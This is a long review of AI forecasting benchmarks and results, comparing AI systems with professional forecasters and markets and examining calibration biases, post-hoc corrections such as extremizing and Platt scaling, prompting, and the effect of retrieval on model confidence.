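$$\text{adjusted score} = B_{\text{forecaster}} - B_{\text{market}}$$

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. This adjustment lets ForecastBench compare forecasters who answered different questions. The leaderboard then converts the scores to an index where higher is better and always answering 50% gets about 50.

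FutureEval, run by Metaculus, puts professional forecasters and AI systems on the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, 173 automated forecasters, or bots, took part in a tournament with 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

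The main comparison is between the professionals' combined forecast and that of the ten best bots. Wilson chose those ten by their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on the shared ones. The score for each yes/no question is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right),$$

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots give 70% to an event and the professionals give 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't.

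### Results against human forecasters

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed almost the whole gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports another near tie the following season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
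| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

(The last margin is an estimate from the reported p-value of 0.935.) If all the questions had been yes/no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 1% less. Neither of the 2026 results is statistically significant, and neither is the change between them. The 2026 results make a gap like that of mid-2025 very unlikely, though they don't prove that the two teams are equally good.

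These scores are for the best systems, which combine models with search, repeated forecasts and other processing. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring, the best bot using a single model with Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th. Among individuals, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

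The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, has about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, as AFP and the Hindustan Times reported.

Luck can affect results a lot when there are only fifty questions, especially when many bots enter and only the best get attention. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Forecasters also seem to rank higher if they answer most of the questions, which is easier for a bot than for a person with a job. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, and also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who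 had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that group.

By July 2026, several systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

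The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test in some ways, because dataset questions favour a forecaster that can process a lot of data and work out base rates. It also cautions that the margins of error overlap substantially, that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the data are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### The dispute over parity

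The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with current AI systems depends on a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to this extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its objection is still sound, because the humans and the AI systems mostly answered different questions, and their scores are comparable only if the adjustment for difficulty works.

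Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, when discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. Taking the median of their forecasts captures some of the benefit of a team, though not what they would have learned from discussion. FutureEval avoids the problem of an old baseline, and its professionals could see and comment on one another's forecasts. Its near ties are therefore useful independent support for rough parity. (Good Judgment's remark that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin" dates from July, before the 2026 results came out.)

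Another objection is that AI systems may do well on market questions by copying the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus estimates how much seeing the price improves a system's forecasts.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
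| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They did better with the price, but not as well as if they had copied it unchanged. Three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the displayed price. But Cassi's system scored higher than either form of copying would have, so copying alone is unlikely to explain its result. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some used it in their reasoning.

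A stricter test by Dominus compared 527 entries with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters "were handed", but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat that price, by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two separately because other people had already singled them out. This argument holds for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same benchmark.

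Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI at times below 90%. This single case is weak evidence of who was better calibrated. A forecast of 92% has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens, so forecasting 100% improved the score very little, and it would have received the worst possible score, 1, if the cut had not come.

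### Accuracy and calibration in live tests

The headline results of ForecastBench and FutureEval measure accuracy. Both use proper scoring rules, which penalise miscalibration, but a forecaster can score well without being calibrated. For example, a forecaster who gives 72% to the right outcome every time is underconfident by 28 points but has a Brier score of 0.078, about as good as the market prices on ForecastBench.

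The comparison with the market has the same limitation. Because the forecaster and the market face the same questions, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition cancels:

$$B_{\text{market}} - B_{\text{AI}} = (\text{RES}_{\text{AI}} - \text{RES}_{\text{market}}) - (\text{REL}_{\text{AI}} - \text{REL}_{\text{market}})$$

An AI system can therefore beat the market either by better distinguishing likely from unlikely events (higher resolution) or by being better calibrated (lower reliability term). *Foresight Arena* (2026), which presents a benchmark based on this split, predicts that heavily traded markets will already be close to calibrated. An AI's lead would then have to come from resolution, and the paper predicts a lead of only 0.01 to 0.03. A system that copied such a market's prices would be well calibrated without any forecasting skill of its own.

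Prophet Arena, the live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, reports calibration. It takes new events every day from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for betting on events, and records the models' probabilities before the events resolve. Every model gets the same news summaries and current market prices. The next table covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
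|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The market had the second-best Brier score and the worst ECE of the six. Llama 4 Scout was slightly better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash but clearly less accurate. GPT-5's Brier score was only 0.003 better than the market's, and better calibration alone could explain the difference, because the two ECEs imply reliability terms of at least 0.002 for GPT-5 and 0.005 for the market. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts lost money, returning 94 cents per dollar.

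These are good calibration results, but seeing market prices helped the models. In a smaller test on 100 events, models that saw only the prices did almost as well as those that also saw the news. The sample includes 72,136 yes/no contracts, but its variety is limited because contracts on the same event are closely linked and 76% of the events were sports. However, the paper reports similar patterns after reweighting the events towards a more even mix of topics.

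Several models beat the market on forecasts made well in advance, but the market did better in the last hours before resolution, when its prices reflected news faster. The results in the table exclude forecasts made within three hours of resolution.

Models appear much worse calibrated on KalshiBench, a backtest that uses questions from the same exchange. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested models on 300 markets that had already resolved in October and November 2025, without giving them news or prices. The reported ECE was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, from which Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

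The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably a mistake. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and the confidence that the answer is Yes. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly stating its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The calculation then treated a 95% confident No as a 95% forecast of Yes. The other three models, except for Claude, seem to have made the same mistake less often.

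Nel's results also include each model's average confidence in its chosen side, which this confusion should hardly affect.

| Model | Reported ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
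| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% |

All five models still look overconfident, though with 300 questions, Claude's average gap is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, so the case that reasoning harms calibration is weak. Claude was overconfident at both extremes. Of the 36 events it gave less than a 10% chance, 7 happened, and of the 20 it gave more than a 90% chance, only 14 did.

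The models and questions differ between the two benchmarks, but the news and prices in Prophet Arena probably explain much of the difference in calibration. Neither benchmark covers the specialised systems that now match professionals. Some developers of FutureEval bots recommend steps to reduce overconfidence, but developers in Wilson's survey disagreed about adjusting probabilities after the forecast. Good calibration in a tournament system wouldn't show that the model inside it is calibrated.

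### Conditional questions

Most tournament questions are about whether an event will happen. Conditional questions are about how likely one event is if another happens first, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Decision makers often need such forecasts, but good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

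Calibration is harder to check for conditional forecasts because each one can be scored only if its condition comes true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crash if the Democrats win and 6% if they lose. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, so the difference of 4 percentage points, which a voter might care about, can't be checked against any outcome.

Even if both forecasts are calibrated, the difference between them may not be the effect of the election. Alexander gives the example of a weak economy that helps the opposition win and then stays weak. A bad economy would be more likely after a Democratic win, even if the win did nothing to cause it. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. It is unclear how well results from a game will apply to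 real policy.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one of them in September. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

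A single miss like this is weak evidence of miscalibration. If a calibrated forecaster makes twenty independent forecasts of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the events happens, and people will remember that one. Counting the other forecasters who missed the same event adds little, because their forecasts all failed on one development. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and the median answer in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

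A run of misses on different questions, all in the same direction, is more informative. Todd compares forecasts with results on several measures:

- **Length of software tasks.** Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July.
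- **Use at work.** Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- **Mathematics and programming tests.** Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026 were higher than most, at 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. AI systems had already scored 40% and 53% by the end of 2025.

If forecasters' middle estimates are calibrated, outcomes should exceed them about half the time. If the five questions here were independent, the chance of all five estimates being too low would be 1 in 32, but they aren't. Todd attributes many of the misses to forecasters not knowing whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. One wrong judgement about that trend could make all five estimates too low, and the chance of that is far higher than 1 in 32.

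Misses in successive years are stronger evidence, because forecasters have had a chance to correct their earlier mistakes. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts do not think there is a real problem. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after a correction at the end of 2025. Forecasters also haven't underestimated everything about AI. Most expected it to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

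Most of these forecasts came from people, so they provide little direct evidence about the calibration of AI forecasters. But they show how a system could have a good tournament record despite being poorly calibrated on one subject. If 5% of the questions are about AI progress and the system's forecasts are 30 points too low on all of them, its average error across the tournament rises by only 1.5 points.

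## Systematic biases in the probabilities models give

A tournament score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the outcomes, but not whether they are too high, too low or too close to 50%. A reliability diagram, which plots the share of events that happened against the average forecast, can show the direction of the error. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The next table gives an invented example of each common bias.

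| Bias | Example | Position of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Events given 30% happen 19% of the time, and events given 70% happen 81% | Below the diagonal on the left, above it on the right |
| Overconfidence | Events given 10% happen 25% of the time, and events given 90% happen 75% | Above the diagonal on the left, below it on the right |
| Acquiescence bias | Events given 40% happen 30% of the time, and events given 70% happen 60% | Below the diagonal everywhere |
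| Favouring the status quo | Changes given 20% happen 30% of the time, and continuations given 80% happen 70% | Above the diagonal where Yes means change, below it where Yes means no change |
| Rounding | Forecasts of 68%, 71% and 72% all become 70% | Bunched at a few values, close to the diagonal |

If a tester plots all questions together, a model's bias towards the status quo can look like overconfidence, because the low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high. To tell the two apart, the tester has to plot questions where Yes means change separately from the rest. There seems to be no direct study of this kind for language models. A model that usually forecasts No isn't necessarily biased, since most events people ask about don't happen by the deadline.

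Rounding does little harm to calibration because upward and downward changes roughly cancel. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are evenly spread, rounding them to the nearest 5 percentage points raises the Brier score by about 0.0002, and rounding to the nearest 10 raises it by about 0.0008. Rounding matters more for rare events. A forecaster who never goes below 5% gives events with a 1% chance at least five times the right probability, which looks like hedging.

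### Early evidence

The best-known evidence of acquiescence bias in forecasts comes from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* by Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024). They asked twelve models 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The average forecast was 57% and the median 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with a calibrated crowd and the same average forecast, there would be roughly a 10% chance that 14 or fewer events happened. The paper's significance test compares 1,007 individual forecasts with 50%, so it shows that the models tended to forecast above 50%, but not that those forecasts were too high for these questions. Schoenegger and colleagues also call the combined forecast overconfident, but they use that word for any calibration curve below the diagonal, including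 one caused only by a lean towards Yes.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, found that their forecasting system tended to hedge. The system gave news summaries to versions of GPT-4 and combined six forecasts into one. It beat the human crowd on validation questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246. But it did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave low probabilities. The system was well calibrated overall, and most of its remaining error was underconfidence.

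Halawi and colleagues hypothesized that safety training had taught the model to hedge, but they did not compare the model with a version from before that training. Parts of their system may also have contributed to the hedging. The final forecast was an average, and to prevent overconfidence they had removed training examples whose forecasts differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points.

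Metaculus noticed a similar difference in a 2024 tournament. Professionals were willing to forecast below 2% or above 90%, while bots stayed closer to 50%. That alone doesn't prove the bots were hedging, since a forecaster with less information should stay closer to the base rate.

### Hedging and overconfidence in newer models

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIA Forecaster* that language models still hedge too much. Their system, built mainly on OpenAI's o3, makes ten separate forecasts, each with its own news search. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them.

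As evidence, they quote o3's reasoning about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. The model wrote that it was lowering its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknown risks. The record survived, but a single outcome can't show that 97% was too low, especially as the month included the Olympics.

Moving the system's forecasts away from 50% made them more accurate, which is better evidence of hedging. Alur and colleagues think the hedging likely comes from post-training on human feedback. But almost the same adjustment worked best for the median forecasts of superforecasters, who have had no such training. Combined forecasts are often underconfident even when every individual forecaster is calibrated. If several people reach 70% from different evidence, all the evidence together may justify 80% or more, but their average is still 70%.

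Single forecasts, by contrast, are often overconfident. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The models' stated forecasts were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.104 and 0.164. All five models that Nel tested without news on KalshiBench also looked overconfident.

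In Dai and colleagues' study, 83% of the test events did not happen. Forecasting 17% for every event would have scored 0.141, better than the uncorrected forecasts of any of the seven models (0.146 to 0.185). Some of what Dai and colleagues call overconfidence may therefore be a tendency to overestimate how often things happen.

Measured calibration also depends on how confidence is obtained. For Llama 3.3, the ECE was 0.119 for stated forecasts but 0.265 when calculated from the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the model had written out its reasoning. Dai and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning amplifies the model's preference for one answer, which pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1.

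*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models differed in calibration on 104 football matches even though they made similar predictions. Li and colleagues describe their four Claude models, which had no search, as converging on "the same hedged predictions". The correlation between models' errors rose from 0.42 on the older markets to 0.62 on the newer ones, mostly because of the Claude models. Hedging was largely appropriate there because the models had little information about each question.

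The newest test of a correction for hedging suggests that it may not always be needed. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a news search and tested it on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Platt scaling, the kind of correction that had helped the AIA Forecaster, made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

Whether forecasts are overconfident or too cautious seems to depend more on how a system produces them than on how recent it is, and the evidence doesn't show a general shift from hedging to overconfidence over time. Single answers made without search tend to be overconfident, while averages of several forecasts made with search tend to be too cautious. Post-training often makes models overconfident about facts and could also teach them to sound cautious about the future, but none of these studies isolates its effect on forecasts.

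### Asking the opposite question

A direct test for acquiescence bias is to ask whether an event will happen and, separately, whether it will not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If a model gives 60% for the first and 55% for the second, it is leaning towards Yes.

Such a lean guarantees miscalibration on a set that contains both versions of every question. Exactly half the correct answers in that set are Yes, so if the probabilities in each pair add up to 115%, the average forecast of 57.5% is 7.5 points too high. A model can pass the test without forecasting well, for example by always answering 50%.

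The test has to keep the sign of the gap to reveal a lean. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), which studies simulated opinions, does this by recording whether the sum is above or below one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the size of the gap instead:

$$v = \frac{|F(P)+F(\neg P)-1|}{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(P))+F(\neg P)(1-F(\neg P))+\beta}}$$

$F(P)$ and $F(\neg P)$ are the forecasts for the event and its opposite, and $\beta$ is a constant in the denominator. A gap of a given size counts for more when the forecasts are close to 0 or 1. The formula measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, but not whether they lean towards Yes or No.

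GPT-5.1 did poorly on this kind of test. Yuan and colleagues report an average squared gap of 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduced this and similar inconsistencies by 42%, so much of the problem was random variation between runs. Squaring removes the sign of each gap, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 was biased towards Yes.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested consistency more broadly by asking 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a share's next-day return, including opposites and combinations. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38% to two events that could not both happen, but 82% to the event that one or the other would.

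The measure of inconsistency is the profit, per unit staked, that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. It equals the smallest $x$ such that changing each probability by at most $x$ could make them all consistent. The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Rounding can't explain the inconsistencies, because the prompt asked for four decimal places. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the inconsistencies tenfold.

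In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. In English, the models answered "no" to yes-or-no questions more often than they chose the corresponding option when the question named two alternatives, such as "valid" and "void". Braun concludes that the models favour "no", whichever alternative it stands for.

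The paper's own counts suggest instead that four of the five models leaned towards Yes. The shares of Yes answers to "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" should add up to 100%. Across the English tasks, they added up to between 117% and 129% for those four models and 93% for GPT-4o. The version with two named alternatives may be a poor baseline, since four of the models chose the first alternative in 63% to 88% of cases, possibly because of its position. The awkward wording of "Do you disagree" may also have confused the models.

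These were classification questions for older models, so they provide little evidence about forecasts. Whether current models lean towards Yes when forecasting remains unclear.

### Correcting forecasts after the fact

A forecaster whose bias is known can correct its probabilities without changing the model. The usual correction for hedging is extremizing, which moves each forecast $p$ away from 50%:

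$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 1.73$, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.540/(0.540 + 0.125), or 81%. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 90% becomes 98%, and 50% stays the same. Setting $a$ below 1 moves forecasts towards 50% and so corrects overconfidence.

Extremizing can't correct a lean towards Yes. It would have raised a forecast of 57%, the average in the silicon crowd study, to 62%, even further from the 45% of events that happened. Platt scaling can also shift all the forecasts up or down. In the version that Alur and colleagues derive, this takes a second number, $d$:

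$$p' = \frac{d\,p^a}{d\,p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, a forecast of 60% becomes 43%.

The AIA Forecaster uses the simpler formula with $a = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, a value proposed by Neyman and Roughgarden. Alur and colleagues chose it in advance to avoid overfitting the correction to their test questions. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The correction hardly moves forecasts near 50%, and correct forecasts near 0% or 100% already have almost no error.

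The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator of Dai and colleagues also takes the question into account. A small language model reads it along with another model's forecast and produces a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. The distribution is a mixture of Beta curves, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and "Bernoulli" refers to the yes/no outcome.

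The calibrator learned from both outcomes and human forecasts on 7,824 questions. Outcomes alone can't determine how wide its Beta curve should be, because a narrow curve and a wide one with the same mean, such as 60%, have the same log loss on a yes/no outcome. Disagreement among human forecasters, or changes in a market's price, provide information about the width.

| Model | Brier score: original | Platt | Calibrator | ECE: original | Platt | Calibrator |
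|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.050 |

Calibration improves a lot, but much of the improvement in Brier score probably comes from learning how rarely the events in this set happen. Always forecasting 17% would have scored only slightly worse than the corrected forecasts of the last three models. A version of the calibrator that saw only the question scored 0.140, and adding Claude's forecasts lowered the score to about 0.125.

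Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator can also reorder forecasts, because it can assign different probabilities to two questions that had the same original forecast. For Claude, this raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742.

### Why a correction can fail on new questions

A correction helps only if the bias has the same direction on the new questions. Suppose a model gives 70% to a group of events and 81% of them happen. Extremizing the forecast to 81% removes an error of 11 points. If only 60% of the events given 70% happen in another set of questions, the same correction increases the error from 10 points to 21, and the squared error more than quadruples.

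A change in the base rate can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives 40% to some events in the first set, and 20% of them happen. A correction fitted to that set will turn 40% into 20%. If 40% of the events given 40% happen in a second set, the original forecasts are calibrated there and the corrected ones are 20 points too low.

This appears to have happened when Dai and colleagues applied their corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Platt scaling, fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, raised the ECE for Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148. The corrected forecasts were on the correct side 83% of the time on the original test questions but only 60% on Kalshi. If they were nearly always for No, as the 83% suggests, a far larger share of events must have happened in the Kalshi set than in the original test set. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered the ECE to 0.059, probably because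 it had access to the questions' text.

A correction can also worsen the calibration of a model that doesn't need it. For a version of Qwen3-32B already trained to forecast, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.061 on the original test questions.

The AIA Forecaster lost less accuracy when its correction was fitted to a different set of questions. Its Brier score was 0.1140 without correction. Platt scaling fitted to ForecastBench questions, leaving out the question under test each time, lowered the score to 0.1071. Fitting it to the questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected lowered the score to 0.1104, about half the improvement.

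Some corrections don't require data on past outcomes. If a model gives 60% to an event and 55% to its opposite, averaging 60% with the 45% implied by the second answer gives 52.5% and removes the inconsistency. Yuan and colleagues found that adjusting GPT-5.1's forecasts to make related questions consistent improved its Brier score by 2.8%, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. A supervising model that read the reasoning behind the related forecasts improved the score by 9.3%, but it had learned from past outcomes.

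### Changing the prompt

Telling a model to avoid a bias doesn't seem to work well, though it would be simpler than correcting its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 ForecastBench questions. One was a plain request for a probability, and the other 37 added instructions such as to consider base rates or beware of overconfidence.

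In the main analysis, no prompt was significantly better than the plain one, and two were significantly worse. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence) raised the Brier score by 0.030, and telling them to propose several forecasts and choose among them raised it by 0.033. A simpler analysis found small gains from three prompts, including two about base rates, but it did not account for all the prompts being tested on the same questions and models.

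Prompts did change how far forecasts were from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 points with the plain prompt and 19.9 with the Bayesian one, which produced the largest distance of any prompt and also made forecasts less accurate. Warning the models about overconfidence had almost no effect on distance or accuracy. A prompt discouraging round numbers, the only direct test of rounding, brought no improvement.

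In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts, including some that combined the best instructions from the first, and added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy after correction for the number of tests. One written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, worsened accuracy, raising the Brier score by 0.023 in the main analysis. These experiments didn't measure calibration, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But Alur and colleagues also found that prompts did little to reduce hedging in their system, so they adjusted the probabilities afterwards.

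## What retrieval does to confidence

Retrieval gives a model documents that can provide new information about the question, which correcting its forecast afterward can't do. Retrieval should help most on unfamiliar questions, but a model may become more confident just because it has documents, even when they don't contain the answer.

### How accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without documents, gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 40 right. It then answers them again with search results, which contain the answer to 50 of the questions. It gets 45 of those right and 15 of the other 50. If the search results raise its confidence to 90% on every question, its calibration gets worse even though its accuracy rises to 60%, because the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

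| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Documents, 90% confidence throughout | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Documents, 90% or 30% depending on whether they contain the answer | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.15 |

The model gives 20 more right answers, but even its Brier score is worse. For retrieval to help fully, the model has to identify which search results contain the answer.

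Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how search affects confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They compared the model answering from memory, the same model prompted to search, and a version trained with reinforcement learning to search. They measured confidence only on the questions that all three got wrong. The last column below is that confidence minus accuracy, a rough estimate of overall overconfidence if the model is about equally confident in its right answers.

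| Questions | Setting | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Memory only | 15.5% | 87.9% | 72 points |
| | Prompted to search | 34.3% | 90.1% | 56 points |
| | Trained to search | 43.1% | 94.8% | 52 points |
| HotpotQA | Memory only | 18.7% | 85.9% | 67 points |
| | Prompted to search | 22.4% | 91.1% | 69 points |
| | Trained to search | 27.4% | 96.7% | 69 points |

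Xuan and colleagues' results show that search makes the model more confident in its mistakes. They conclude that it makes calibration markedly worse, but accuracy on Natural Questions rose so much that overall calibration there probably improved, and calibration on HotpotQA probably changed little. At least half of the total rise in confidence on each dataset came from training that rewarded right answers, and such training can cause overconfidence without any search.

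A tool that runs Python code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems. On one competition set, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without the tool to 87% in the version trained to use it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because running code gives definite feedback, while search results are noisy and ambiguous.

*SMARTCAL* (2024) reports an extreme case in which an older model tended to state 80% confidence whenever it used search. Newer systems vary their confidence more usefully. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web-browsing agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agents were badly overconfident. Their answers with 90% to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average, so confidence was still useful for choosing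 which answers to check.

### Irrelevant, contradictory and insufficient documents

The most direct evidence on how documents affect confidence comes from *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the top three Wikipedia passages from a search. Each model's stated confidence had an average ECE above 0.4.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two passages of another kind. The next table compares each mixture with the correct passage alone. The paper's percentages are shown as percentage points, which seems to be the intended meaning.

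| Added passages | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Rose | Rose moderately | Fell by 9 and 16 points |
| On the topic, but without the answer | Rose | Rose | Fell by 5 and 11 points |
| Supporting a wrong answer | About the same | Rose by 32 and 35 points | Fell by 9 and 16 points |

The models had the same correct passage each time, so irrelevant text gave them no reason to be more confident. Contradictory passages raised ECE the most because the models made more mistakes without becoming less confident. Another model wrote the added passages, and real search results may be less clear-cut. The experiment also doesn't compare results with and without a passage.

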